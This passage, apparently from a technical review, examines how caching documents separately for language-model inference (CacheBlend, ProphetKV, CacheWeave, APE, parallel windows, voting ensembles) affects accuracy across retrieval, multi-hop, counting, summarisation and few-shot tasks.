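$$u(t)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(\big\langle\nabla_{K_\ell(t)}\log p(y),\,\Delta K_\ell(t)\big\rangle+\big\langle\nabla_{V_\ell(t)}\log p(y),\,\Delta V_\ell(t)\big\rangle\Big)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers, and $\Delta K$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes that would bring the token's key and value to their full-prefill state. The gradients measure how strongly the answer's log probability responds to each number in the cache. If raising a number by 1 would increase the log probability by 0.3, and full prefill would raise that number by 0.2, it contributes 0.06. A token with a large error thus scores low if the error doesn't affect the answer. Because recomputing one token changes the value of recomputing others, the oracle chooses tokens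 in several rounds and updates its estimates after each.

Both oracles matched or beat ProphetKV on every model and task. The largest gain over ProphetKV was 9.7 points, for the answer-based oracle with Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMultihopQA. ProphetKV had lowered that score by 5.5 points, so the oracle improved on training alone by about 4 points, or roughly half of the loss that remained after training. Recomputing the right tokens can therefore help a trained model. But this oracle selects tokens using the desired answer, so some of its gain may come from steering the model towards that answer.

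CacheWeave keeps the language model fixed and trains a small selector to imitate the oracles without their privileged information. When a server caches a document, it also stores a short summary vector for each block of tokens at every full-attention layer. When a question arrives, the selector scores each block by comparing its summaries with the question's internal vectors. The server recomputes the highest-scoring blocks, and the model processes the question using the updated cache.

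With a 5% budget, this selector beat both fixed rules on all 12 combinations of model and task, outscoring CacheBlend by an average of 7.2 points and ProphetKV by 3.5. Its average loss relative to full prefill was 1.6%, and its largest was 8.3%, compared with largest losses of 17.5% for ProphetKV and 44.5% for CacheBlend. CacheWeave never scored below the trained model without recomputation, and with a 10% budget it matched full prefill on average.

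Those figures are for choosing single tokens. Choosing blocks of 32 tokens lowered scores by at most 1.1 points and made recomputation faster. With 24,000 tokens of context, the first token then arrived 7.7 to 16.1 times sooner than with full prefill.

The selector must be retrained for each language model, and the training target depends on the task. Pan and colleagues used development data to choose between two targets, and settled on the answer-based oracle for multi-hop questions and the attention-based one for retrieval. They tested only these two kinds of task, so it is unclear how well one selector would handle varied requests such as summaries, code and long conversations.

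## Which tasks survive separate encoding, and which break?

After training, models that encode documents separately perform close to full prefill on some tasks and far below it on others. Without training, performance varies even more by task. Much depends on whether the question tokens must retrieve one fact, two unrelated facts, a fact that can be identified only through another fact, or every match in the context. Summaries, worked examples and texts whose order matters have other requirements.

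A task should probably survive if the question tokens can gather all the necessary information directly, and break if one document can be understood only by reading another. Several results fit this rule, but there are large exceptions.

### One fact from one document

By that rule, looking up a single fact should be safe. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that plain joining works when the documents depend little on one another, as with the fixed parts of a prompt template. In their work on Kamera, Ma and colleagues go further, arguing from the weighted average over documents that single-fact lookups lose nothing. On single-fact questions about two-page documents, accuracy was 0.57 with both full prefill and joined caches.

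The weighted average doesn't prove their point, because separate encoding changes the keys and values that go into it. In another of their tests, Qwen2.5-VL had to find a single image in a long mixed document. Its accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.38, a larger relative loss than the drop from 0.59 to 0.41 on the version that required reasoning over several images.

The collapse of synthetic recall in Zhang and colleagues' sweep showed that the number of competing pieces matters a great deal with text. A lookup therefore survives separate encoding only if the model can still pick out the right piece.

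Reading more documents can outweigh this loss. Ratner and colleagues tested Jurassic-1, a family of models from 2021, on Natural Questions, comparing one window of retrieved documents with three parallel windows of the same size. Three windows did better at every size tested, from one to ten documents per window. However, they also gave the model three times as many documents, so the context was more likely to contain the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much separate encoding by itself hurts performance.

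### Two independent facts, or one that leads to the other

HotpotQA tests the rule more directly because it has two types of question. A comparison question needs one independent fact from each of two documents, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. A bridge question needs a fact that the model can find only after it knows another. To find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, the model must first learn that the singer is Thom Yorke.

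Ratner and colleagues gave two Jurassic-1 models ten documents per question, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. They compared one sequence with five windows of two documents each. The prompts had no worked examples, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly:

| Model | Question type | One sequence (%) | Five windows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 billion parameters | Comparison | 15.3 | 21.5 |
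| 7.5 billion parameters | Bridge | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| 17 billion parameters | Comparison | 20.9 | 28.7 |
| 17 billion parameters | Bridge | 27.1 | 24.0 |

Scores on comparison questions improved by about 40%, while scores on bridge questions fell by 11% to 24%. Both arrangements contained the same documents, so extra text can't explain the gains. Ratner and colleagues conclude that a model can extract the two facts needed for a comparison independently, but has to use one text to interpret the other when it answers a bridge question.

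The opposite changes in both models are good evidence that the question type matters, but the gains on comparisons may not come from combining facts better. Many comparison questions offer two possible answers, so a model that understood the task and guessed should score well above 15%. Most failures must therefore have had another cause, such as an answer in the wrong form, and the windows may have helped with that instead. The ten documents also nearly filled the models' context window, so the gains may have come from using five short windows, which put every document close to the question.

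The measured losses on bridge questions may slightly understate the effect of separate encoding. If Ratner and colleagues distributed the documents at random, the two useful documents shared a window in one question out of nine, so the later document could attend to the earlier one. Even so, the models kept 76% and 89% of their bridge scores, which fits the idea that question tokens can follow a chain of facts over several layers.

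### The Messi and Ronaldo question

An example in the *CacheBlend* paper seems to contradict this result. A model using a joined cache gave a rambling answer when asked how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Ronaldo. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing attention between the two documents and show that the question's attention to the context also changed.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Even with parallel windows, the Jurassic-1 models got more than 70% of comparison questions wrong, so one failure is compatible with an average improvement. The goals question is also harder than a typical comparison because the model has to subtract one number from the other instead of choosing between two names.

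Several other differences could explain the failure:

- **Positions** are an unlikely cause, because Yao and colleagues gave each document its correct place in the sequence.
- **Repeated sinks** are possible. *CacheClip* lists them as a separate cause of poor answers, alongside the missing attention between documents. But two documents produce at most two sinks, and models usually cope well with two pieces. The dummy text in Yao and colleagues' baseline may also have left the second document without a sink of its own.
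- **Discarding the dummy text** could itself have caused the rambling. The same step made some answers too long in the *EPIC* experiments.
- **The model** was a newer one with rotary positions, whereas Jurassic-1 learned a separate vector for each position.

Separating these causes would require repeated trials, and the paper's broader evidence doesn't separate them. Yao and colleagues found that the gap between full prefill and joined caches widens as a RAG system retrieves more chunks. They attribute this to more references between chunks, but more chunks also mean more sinks and more competition for attention, which could also widen the gap.

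Later tests give little reason to think that comparisons generally survive separate encoding. Pan and colleagues reported in 2026 that Qwen3-4B scored near zero on 2WikiMultihopQA, so it must have failed nearly all the comparison questions in that dataset too.

Separate encoding hurts performance on some bridge questions but not others. On two-page documents, Ma and colleagues found that joining separately computed caches lowered accuracy on questions requiring several facts from 0.41 to 0.28 for a model with latent attention, and from 0.28 to 0.15 for one with grouped-query attention. They reproduced the loss by blocking attention between the pages in a single pass, which rules out wrong positions as the cause. But when they gave a model the two relevant paragraphs of a MuSiQue question as text, joining the caches caused no loss.

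Both tests used two pieces, so the number of pieces can't explain the difference. Ma and colleagues think separate encoding hurts images and video more because their tokens are redundant and get much of their meaning from other parts of the context. Length may also matter, since a model has little to search through in two paragraphs without distractors. In ordinary RAG prompts, which have distractors, unmodified models' performance drops much more on questions that combine several articles than on questions about one document.

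### Why finding every match is so hard

Multi-value retrieval has no chain of facts at all, and yet it is one of the tasks that suffer most, even after training.

The task comes from the benchmark *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The standard version hides four sentences in a long text made up of essays. Each sentence assigns a "special magic number" to the same word, and the model must list all the numbers assigned to that word. The prompt ends with the opening words of an answer, and the scorer checks which of the expected numbers appear in the model's output.

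Extra words don't lower a score, so wordy answers don't explain the low scores. The numbers are random, so a model can't recall them from training or guess them, as it sometimes can with trivia or yes-or-no questions. This makes the losses look larger than in question answering.

The difficulty must come from having several matches at once, because failed lookups don't explain the scores either. The model that Tachibana and colleagues trained almost never failed when there was only one value to find. If finding four values took four separate lookups, each as likely to succeed as that one, the model would have found nearly all of them. It returned about two of the four on average.

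A plausible explanation is that the model can't easily tell the matches apart. Suppose an attention head searching for the word from a question token gives four matching sentences equal scores. The head then returns the average of four different numbers instead of any one of them. To write the first number, the model has to select one sentence. To write the next, it has to search for the same word again but exclude the sentence it has already used.

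Full prefill can help with this because the second sentence can attend to the first, so its keys and values can mark it as another number for a word that already has one. The keys and values of the third and fourth sentences can do the same. With separate encoding, a sentence alone in its document has the keys and values of a first mention, and only its position and the surrounding text distinguish it from the others.

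No experiment has isolated this mechanism, but it would account for several results:

- Training recovers single lookups but not multi-value retrieval. A model can learn to encode a document differently, but no amount of training can tell it whether another document mentions the same word.
- ProphetKV repairs this task very well. The tokens it recomputes probably include the matching sentences, and the later ones can then attend to the earlier ones.
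- CacheBlend, which ignores the question, repairs it badly.

Models can fail this task even with full prefill. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B, a 2023 model, often repeated a value on long inputs instead of returning the full set. A joined cache may make this weakness worse.

RULER's multi-query task can also test this explanation. The model must again retrieve four numbers, but each belongs to a different word, so it can search for each one separately. If indistinguishable matches are the problem, a trained model should do much better on this task. Pan and colleagues report that their trained models lost nothing on the other RULER tasks. If those include the multi-query task, the prediction holds. In Tachibana and colleagues' tests at 4,000 tokens, however, the trained model averaged 12.1 points below full prefill. If they averaged RULER's 13 standard tasks equally, multi-value retrieval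 accounts for only 3.6 of those points, so their model must have had trouble with other tasks too.

### Counting and summarising

Some tasks need information from the whole context instead of a few sentences. In one RULER task, the model must list the ten most common words in a long list. Those ten words each appear 30 times, and every other word appears three times. A trained model can do this task with separately encoded pieces if Pan and colleagues' statement covers it.

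This would make sense, because relative frequency survives in a weighted average. Every occurrence of a word adds to its share of the attention, whichever document it is in. An exact count is probably harder. In full prefill, each mention can attend to the earlier ones and keep something like a running total, but with separate encoding that total restarts in each document. Questions such as "how many of these reports mention a fire?" should therefore behave more like multi-value retrieval than like the common-words task. Contradictions between documents should behave more like comparisons, since the question tokens can attend to both claims directly. These are predictions from the mechanism, not measured results.

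The effect on summarization is harder to judge. Yao and colleagues measured word overlap with reference summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, and plain joining scored 0.03 to 0.25 lower than CacheBlend. One of their two datasets, MultiNews, requires a summary of several news articles on one event. The other, SAMSum, requires a summary of a new dialogue, following examples of other dialogues and their summaries, so a loss there may reflect trouble learning from examples rather than trouble combining sources.

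Yang and colleagues tested APE, their corrected form of separate encoding, on long inputs cut into segments for Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model with a window of about 8,000 tokens. APE scored higher than full prefill on ten of eleven tasks, but the comparison favours APE because full prefill could use only the text that fitted in the window. The exception was MultiNews, where APE scored 22.40 and full prefill 23.63. APE scored slightly higher than full prefill on summaries of meetings and government reports, where each input's segments come from one continuous text.

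This pattern would make sense if summarizing several articles well depends on noticing which passages repeat each other. But the differences are about one point, and word overlap is a poor measure of summary quality, as the paired comparison of KV Packet's summaries showed.

### Worked examples

When the context consists of worked examples, each one makes sense without the others. Ratner and colleagues compared one window of examples with three windows, using nine models and 15 classification datasets. The datasets ranged from film reviews with two labels to customer requests with 150.

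The extra examples made little difference on tasks with six or fewer labels. On tasks with more than six, they raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 to 8.7 points for the Jurassic-1 models and 2.3 to 7.1 points for the LLaMA models, with larger gains in larger models. On BANKING77, whose labels are 77 types of request to a bank, the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 improved from 55.3% to 70.9%. For the Jurassic-1 models, the average gain had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the number of labels.

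Because datasets differ in more than their labels, Ratner and colleagues also compared coarse and fine labels for the same texts. For questions sorted by the kind of answer they require, the average gain was 2.6 points with six labels and 8.1 with 50. For commands to a home assistant, the gain was 2.5 points with 18 labels and 9.0 with 68.

This is probably because additional windows can cover more labels. If a window holds 60 examples and there are 77 labels, at least 17 labels have no example. Three windows hold 180 examples, enough for at least two per label. With only two labels, a single window already has plenty of examples of each.

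So the gains come from having three times as many examples, despite separate encoding. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, splitting the same examples into more pieces only lowered accuracy. Their selection experiment with 64 pieces also supports the coverage explanation. On a task with six labels, attending only to the best piece gave about 45% accuracy, close to the best result of 48%. On tasks with dozens of labels, the gap was usually larger.

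Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, repeated the classification tests with LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-13B. They also found gains of 4.9 and 7.7 points on BANKING77. Averaging the predictions from separate windows did about as well. But on the six-label question dataset, the parallel windows lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 73.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 79.3% to 64.9% for Vicuna-13B, despite the extra examples. Ratner and colleagues had found almost no change on that dataset with the same LLaMA model. Results with few labels evidently depend a lot on the setup, including which examples the researchers draw.

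Separate encoding can score almost as well as full prefill on the same input once the attention has been corrected. The APE experiments included four reasoning tasks with many worked examples, about 32,000 tokens in all. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9.7% without examples, 40.3% with full prefill and 39.2% with APE, so APE kept 96% of the gain from the examples. One of the four tasks provides little evidence, because the model scored only 8.9% on it with either method.

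### Step-by-step reasoning

Worked examples can also show a model how to reason in steps before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this on 500 HotpotQA questions. They wrote up to 18 examples of multi-step reasoning and divided them among two or three windows. The prompts contained no source documents, so the models had to answer from memory. The table gives the percentage of exact matches:

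| Examples | Windows | Examples per window | LLaMA-7B, one sequence | LLaMA-7B, windows | Vicuna-13B, one sequence | Vicuna-13B, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 14.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 18.6 | 0.7 | 23.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 20.1 | 19.1 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 24.1 | 22.8 |
| 18 | 3 | 6 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 22.8 |

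With one example per window, performance collapsed almost completely. With two or more examples, it fell by at most 3.9 points, and usually by less than two points.

The repeated position numbers, which Yang and colleagues suggest confuse the model, can't be the main cause of the collapse, because positions also repeat when each window has several examples. Repeated sinks can't be the main cause either. Three windows contain three sinks whether they hold three examples in total or six, yet LLaMA-7B scored 0.7% with three examples and 16.3% with six.

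The recovery seems to depend on having more than one example in a window. In such a window, a new question follows a finished answer, just as the test question does at the end of the prompt. A window with a single example lacks this transition, so the model may fail to recognise that it should start on a new question in the same format. This is a guess, but it fits the sudden recovery better than a general loss of reasoning ability would.

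Yang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. Reasoning errors, such as false inferences and misread questions, made up 16% of the errors with one sequence and 34% with parallel windows. These percentages are consistent with 14 of 86 errors and 30 of 88. Most of the remaining errors in both groups were invented facts. The increase suggests that parallel windows make reasoning worse, but the sample is small and the models date from 2023.

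School mathematics kept the largest gap to full prefill in the APE experiments, and the researchers suspect that APE becomes less effective as tasks get more complex. But even without corrections, the models solved more than a third of the problems with every worked example encoded separately, so putting one example in each window doesn't always make accuracy collapse. These were chat models, which can reason in steps without worked examples.

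Training doesn't necessarily help with such tasks. The same researchers tested CEPED, which adds a separately trained encoder to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even with many more examples, CEPED only matched one-example full prefill on trivia, and it did worse on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On MultiNews it scored well below a plain joined cache. They attribute this to its training on raw text without instructions, so the result is evidence about training data more than about separate encoding.

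All these windows held examples rather than documents, so the results don't show whether a model can reason step by step about separately encoded documents. In principle, writing down the intermediate fact should make bridge questions easier.

### Order and references between documents

Some texts can't be understood alone. A page may refer to "the object shown earlier", a contract may use a term that another section defines, and a program may call a function from another file. Ma and colleagues report that a model using concatenated caches still answers fluently in these cases but no longer connects the reference to the right object.

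One repair stores a compressed record of the context a segment gains from earlier segments, then adds it back when the cache is reused. On video questions that required linking different frames, this restored the full-prefill decision 97% of the time. Methods that recompute 10% to 15% of the tokens did little better than plain joining. For these tasks, the missing context itself seems to matter, and it is spread over too many tokens to restore by recomputing a small share of them.

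The order of the earlier segments mattered less than their content. Ma and colleagues rearranged the segments before a cached one and compared a record made for the exact order with an average over other orders. For Qwen2.5-VL, the exact record closed 94% of the gap to full-prefill predictions and the average closed 92%. For two other models, the exact record closed 92% and 94% of the gap, and the average closed 87% for both. A server could therefore store one record for all orders of the same segments. Order still matters to the question, because the model needs each segment's position to determine what happened first.

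RULER's variable-tracking task tests whether a model can follow references between passages. Statements such as "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered over a long context, and the model must list every variable that has a given value. The standard version has a chain of four links. If this is among the tasks on which Pan and colleagues' trained models lost no accuracy, separate encoding does not prevent a model from following explicit references. Pronouns and vague descriptions would be harder, because a document encoded alone may give no clue to what they refer to.

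APE scored much higher than full prefill on two code-completion tasks, 66.1 against 53.2 and 49.4 against 38.2, though full prefill again had less text to work with. Yang and colleagues also put the last 500 tokens of code into the query, so the lines just before the completion could attend to everything else. The gains show that code far from the completion remains useful when encoded separately, but not how much is lost when a model needs to trace a function through several files.

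### The tasks compared

The results below for unmodified models come from concatenating the caches without further changes, except that documents sometimes share positions. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from several models or independent groups with equal inputs, and "weak" if it comes from one experiment, an indirect measure or a mixed dataset.

| Task | Unmodified models | After training | Evidence |
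|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from one document | Little loss with two pieces of text, almost total failure with 16 | Equal to full prefill at 4,000 tokens | Strong |
| Independent facts from two documents | Better than full prefill in 2022, near-total failure in a 2026 test with mixed questions | 71.8 against 80.0 on the same mixed questions | Weak |
| A fact that depends on another | 11% to 24% lower in 2022; no loss with two short paragraphs; much larger losses with many documents | Up to 14% below full prefill | Strong for the loss, weak for its cause |
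| Every matching item | 41 against 100 with about 16 pieces | 10.7 and 36.9 points below full prefill | Strong |
| Most frequent words | No separate result | Apparently no loss | Weak |
| Summaries of several documents | Lower word overlap than with repaired caches | Similar overlap, but a model judge preferred full prefill | Moderate |
| Classification from examples | Half the accuracy with the same examples in 16 pieces; gains with three times as many examples and many labels | No separate result | Strong |
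| Step-by-step reasoning from examples | Collapse with one example per window in 2023 models, small losses with more | Poor results from one 2024 method | Moderate |
| References between documents | Large losses on images and video | Apparently no loss when the references are explicit | Weak |

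## Does a joined cache do more than a vote among separately read documents?

Separate encoding does the least harm when each document could support an answer by itself, as in classifying a text from labelled examples. This may be because a model with a joined cache gives an answer close to the average of those it would give after reading each document alone, without combining their contents at all.

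Such an average is an ensemble. The model runs once per document, always with the same question, and the system averages its predictions:

$$p(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p(y\mid D_k,Q)$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to one. The 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation combined passages this way, either for the whole answer or word by word. Fusion-in-Decoder dropped the average, and its decoder can reason over all the passages jointly, according to *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021).

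An ensemble averages over the documents only after the last layer. A joined cache also averages over them, but inside every attention head at every layer, so later layers can compute with the mixture.

### A question that a vote cannot answer

Suppose Document 1 gives the height of Alder Tower as 180 metres, Document 2 gives the height of Birch Tower as 190 metres, and the question is which tower is taller. With a joined cache, one attention head can copy 180 into a question token's vector, another can copy 190, and a later layer can compare them. In an ensemble, no vector contains both numbers. With only Document 1, the model has to guess whether Birch Tower is taller than 180 metres. If both heights count as tall, it might give Alder 60% from Document 1 and Birch 60% from Document 2, which average to a tie.

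An ensemble could still get this question right if the model's probabilities reflected small differences in height. If the model gave Birch a 62% probability after reading Document 2, because 190 metres is slightly taller, the average would favour Birch by 51% to 49%. Comparison questions are therefore a weaker test of combining documents than they seem.

A question about equality is harder. Suppose each tower is either 180 or 190 metres tall, and the question is whether they have the same height. Let $a_h$ be the probability of "yes" when Document 1 gives height $h$, and $b_h$ the same for Document 2. With equal weights, the ensemble is right in all four cases only if

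$$a_{180}+b_{180}>1,\quad a_{190}+b_{190}>1,\quad a_{180}+b_{190}<1,\quad a_{190}+b_{180}<1$$

The first two conditions require the four probabilities to add up to more than 2, and the last two require them to add up to less than 2. No set of probabilities can meet all four conditions, so an ensemble gets at most three of the four cases right. A joined cache that scored well above 75% on a balanced test like this, with one-word answers, would have to be doing more than averaging. The published comparisons use tasks that distinguish the two less clearly.

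### Classification

The best evidence for the deflationary reading comes from the 2023 study of parallel windows by Yang and colleagues. They gave LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-13B three windows of labelled examples on 11 classification datasets, with ten random draws of examples for each. The ensemble used the same windows as three separate prompts and added up the scores for each label. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of the datasets:

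| Dataset | Labels | LLaMA-7B, one window | Parallel windows | Ensemble | Vicuna-13B, one window | Parallel windows | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.5 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| TREC Fine | 50 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| NLU Intent | 68 | 60.3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
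| BANKING77 | 77 | 41.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| CLINIC150 | 150 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 68.1 | 68.2 |

Across 11 datasets and two models, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points in 19 of 22 comparisons, and in 12 their reported scores were identical. The ensemble reproduced the failures as well as the gains, including LLaMA-7B's nine-point drop on TREC. The only large gap was on TREC Fine with LLaMA-7B. There, the ensemble's average and spread over the ten draws exactly match those for Vicuna-13B, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

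Yang and colleagues conclude that Parallel Context Windows is "simply a weighted sum ensemble". This is reasonable for classification, because every window contains the same kind of material, the model can predict a label from any one of them, and further windows mostly add votes. The close agreement between Parallel Context Windows and an ensemble is still surprising, because the model combines information from the windows in every layer. Comparing the predictions one by one would show whether the two methods also make the same mistakes.

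The experiment can't show whether a joined cache would combine two facts when a question requires it, because these tasks never do.

### Voting on every word

An ensemble can do more if it votes on each word instead of on the whole answer. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, keep each retrieved document's cache separate and run the model on each one in parallel, together with the question. An extra run has no document, so its predictions come from the model's memory alone.

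Let $s_k(v)$ be the score that stream $k$ gives to token $v$ before the softmax, $s_0(v)$ the score without a document, and $r_k$ the document's relevance between 0 and 1, according to the search component and a second ranking model. The adjusted score is

$$\hat s_k(v)=(1+\beta)\,s_k(v)-\beta\,s_0(v)+\gamma\log r_k$$

The system picks the token with the highest adjusted score in any stream. The terms with $\beta$ favour tokens that the document made more likely. If two tokens both score 8 with the document, but one scores 6 without it and the other 2, these terms give them 9 and 11 when $\beta=0.5$. The last term favours relevant documents. Corallo and Papotti set $\gamma$ to 2.5, so a token from a document with relevance 0.1 must score about 5.5 higher to beat one from a document with relevance 0.9.

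The system then adds the chosen token to every stream, so each stream can use facts from the other streams' documents. The first stream might supply the fact that Alder Tower is 180 metres tall, and the second that Birch Tower is 190. Both heights are then in the text that all the streams share, so any stream can use them to work out which tower is taller or whether they are equally tall. The impossibility above therefore applies only to an answer given in one step. But the model has to write the facts down first, and the test prompts asked for "a concise answer", which leaves little room to do so.

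Corallo and Papotti illustrate the switching with a HotpotQA question about the 1983 race in which Jeff Wood made his CART debut. The answer is a full sentence whose words come from two relevant documents in turn. Corallo and Papotti describe the model as first using the document with the linking fact and then the one with the answer. The trace is only suggestive, because it shows which stream supplied each word but not whether another stream would have produced the same word.

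They retrieved 90 documents per question and compared their method with full prefill, with the most relevant document alone, and with a joined cache that had APE's corrections. MuSiQue requires several linked facts, Natural Questions usually needs one passage, and QAMPARI asks for lists of answers. The scores are the percentage of answers that contain the expected text:

| Model and dataset | Joined cache (APE) | Vote on every word | Top document alone | Full prefill |
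|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 16 | 64 | 49 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 4 | 21 | 7 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 9 | 85 | 58 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QAMPARI | 7 | 76 | 72 | 86 |
| Mistral-Nemo, HotpotQA | 27 | 66 | 54 | 64 |
| Mistral-Nemo, MuSiQue | 11 | 34 | 17 | 28 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Natural Questions | 38 | 81 | 60 | 76 |
| Mistral-Nemo, QAMPARI | 7 | 71 | 75 | 74 |

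Voting on every word came close to full prefill or beat it in most rows. The scores are whole numbers from a single run, which suggests about 100 questions per dataset, so differences of a few points could be chance. The gap between voting and the joined cache is far too large to be chance.

The joined cache did less than a vote here, since it scored lower than the top document alone in every row. With 90 documents, the cause is probably the same crowding that makes joined caches fail on other prompts with many pieces. This result doesn't show how a joined cache would compare with a vote on a few documents, or after training.

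The voting method also used relevance scores, which the joined cache lacked. Corallo and Papotti found that without them, voting with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64 to 46 on HotpotQA and from 85 to 52 on Natural Questions. Both are slightly below the model's results with the top document alone, but well above the joined cache's 16 and 9.

The gains over the top document alone don't prove that the voting method combined facts from different documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 15 points on HotpotQA but 27 on Natural Questions, where a single passage is usually enough. Much of the gain must come from finding the right document when the search component ranked another one first. HotpotQA is also a weak test of combining documents, because one document gave 74% of the full-prefill score with Llama-3.1-8B and 84% with Mistral-Nemo. On MuSiQue, one document gave only 44% and 61%, so the gains there,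 from 7 to 21 and from 17 to 34, are better evidence that the method combines facts.

How the streams vote also matters. Corallo and Papotti tried two other rules with Llama-3.1-8B, both weighted by relevance:

| Rule for each word | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in any stream | 64 | 85 |
| Average of the probabilities | 56 | 87 |
| Product of the probabilities | 46 | 85 |

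Their explanation is that the first rule lets one document determine one word and another document determine the next, even when their predictions differ. With a product, any document that gives a word a low probability can nearly rule it out, which hurts when only one document contains the next fact. An average dilutes that document's prediction. If two of 90 streams gave the right word a probability of 90% and the rest gave it zero, the unweighted average would be 2%.

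On a conference poster, Corallo and Papotti report that two other methods based on averaging got worse on HotpotQA as the number of documents grew. Their own method stayed between 63 and 65 from 8 documents to 128.

They also report gains over full prefill on LongBench with Qwen3-8B, for example 62.6 against 56.3 on HotpotQA. These gains are weaker evidence about combining documents. The researchers mixed each question's text with two texts from other questions, and a LongBench text for HotpotQA already contains all the passages its question needs. So it appears that a single stream could read those passages together with full attention, and the vote only had to pick the right stream.

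The method saves most of the prefill time. In the most favourable test, the first token arrived after 0.14 seconds instead of 25.5. Generation takes more computation, because 90 documents require 91 streams for every word, while a joined cache requires one. With 65,000 tokens of context and a 512-token answer, the whole response was only about 1.7 times faster than with full prefill.

### Voting first, then joining

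*Superposition Prompting*, from 2024, combines a vote with a joined cache. The model processes a separate copy of the question after each document, which creates parallel paths. The system then estimates each document's relevance from how well the document predicts the question:

$$P(D_k\mid Q)\propto P(Q\mid D_k)\,P(D_k)$$

It discards the weakest paths, joins the caches of the others, including their copies of the question, and generates the answer from the result.

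Much of the reported success comes from discarding paths. On Natural Questions with 20 documents, MPT-7B, a 2023 model, answered 46.5% of questions correctly when only one path was kept, so the final answer did not involve joining documents. Full prefill scored 2.6% and Prompt Cache scored 27.8%. The full-prefill prompts averaged 2,923 tokens, which was too long for these models, so a fairer baseline is a search component that passes on only its best documents. The best such baseline scored 33.8%.

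Keeping more paths helped a little. BLOOMZ-7B1 scored 25.3% with one document, 28.8% with two, 30.1% with four and 27.1% with eight. The gain may only mean that the system kept the right document more often, since one passage usually answers these questions.

For MuSiQue, the method can work in rounds. It picks a document, places it at the front, and processes the remaining documents after it, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. Picking one document in each of four rounds, rather than four at once, raised F1 from 0.159 to 0.182 for BLOOMZ-7B1 and from 0.111 to 0.120 for MPT-7B. Working in rounds restores attention between documents, but a server can no longer reuse the caches of documents picked after the first round. For BLOOMZ-7B1, the theoretical speedup over full prefill fell from 60 times to 4 times.

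Superposition prompting did worse than a plain joined cache when Ma and colleagues tested both as baselines for Block-Attention. Both rows use a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on retrieved passages with ordinary attention, and the scores are accuracy in percent:

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition prompting | 30.1 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 58.9 |
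| Plain joined cache | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 |

Discarding documents that hold the second fact a question needs can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the gap to the plain joined cache was almost the same on Natural Questions (12.4 points) as on 2WikiMultihopQA (12.8). Fractional positions may be part of the problem. The method spreads documents over them, and its developers acknowledge that models with rotary encoding may need fine-tuning to handle them well.

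The Block-Attention model's 72.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA after training is the best sign in these comparisons that a joined cache can do more than a vote. In Ma and colleagues' sample question, the model has to say which of two Manhattan towers is taller, and its printed answer names one without first stating the heights. The model must have either compared the two documents internally or guessed, and a guess would be right half the time. Ma and colleagues didn't run a plain ensemble of the same trained model, so it's unclear how much of the 72.2% a vote could reach.

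## Does the partial success show that attention looks things up only when the question arrives?

After training, a model can often connect facts from documents that it processed separately. One explanation, the late-lookup hypothesis, is that even when a model processes documents together, it normally stores each one in a general form and relates them to one another only when the question tokens attend to them.

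Programmers draw a similar distinction between early and late binding. If a line of code contains the name `town`, a language with early binding settles what the name refers to before the program runs. With late binding, the program resolves the name each time it reaches the line. In the example of Ada and the Po, a model with early binding would link Ada to the river while processing Document 2, whereas one with late binding would make the link when it processes the question.

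### A weak and a strong form

The weak form of the hypothesis is that question tokens can use keys and values that the model computed for each document without attending to the others. The strong form is that even in full prefill, where later documents can attend to earlier ones, the model combines little information across documents before it reaches the question.

Let $K_1$ be the cache of Document 1 ($D_1$), and let $K_2(D)$ be the cache of Document 2 when the model processes it after the text $D$. If the weak form is true, a model should answer about as well from $K_1$ and $K_2(\varnothing)$ as from $K_1$ and $K_2(D_1)$. If the strong form is true, replacing $K_2(D_1)$ with $K_2(D_1')$ should not change the answer, where $D_1'$ is as long as Document 1 but contains different facts.

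Success with a joined cache supports the weak form, provided the answers don't come from memory or luck. The synthetic recall test by Zhang and colleagues is a clean case. Llama-3.1-8B still found 95% of the hidden values when the context was in two pieces. About half the values would have been in the first piece, whose cache is exact, so the model must also have found nearly all of those in the second. Yang and colleagues measured similar directions and lengths in keys from separate texts, which helps explain how this is possible.

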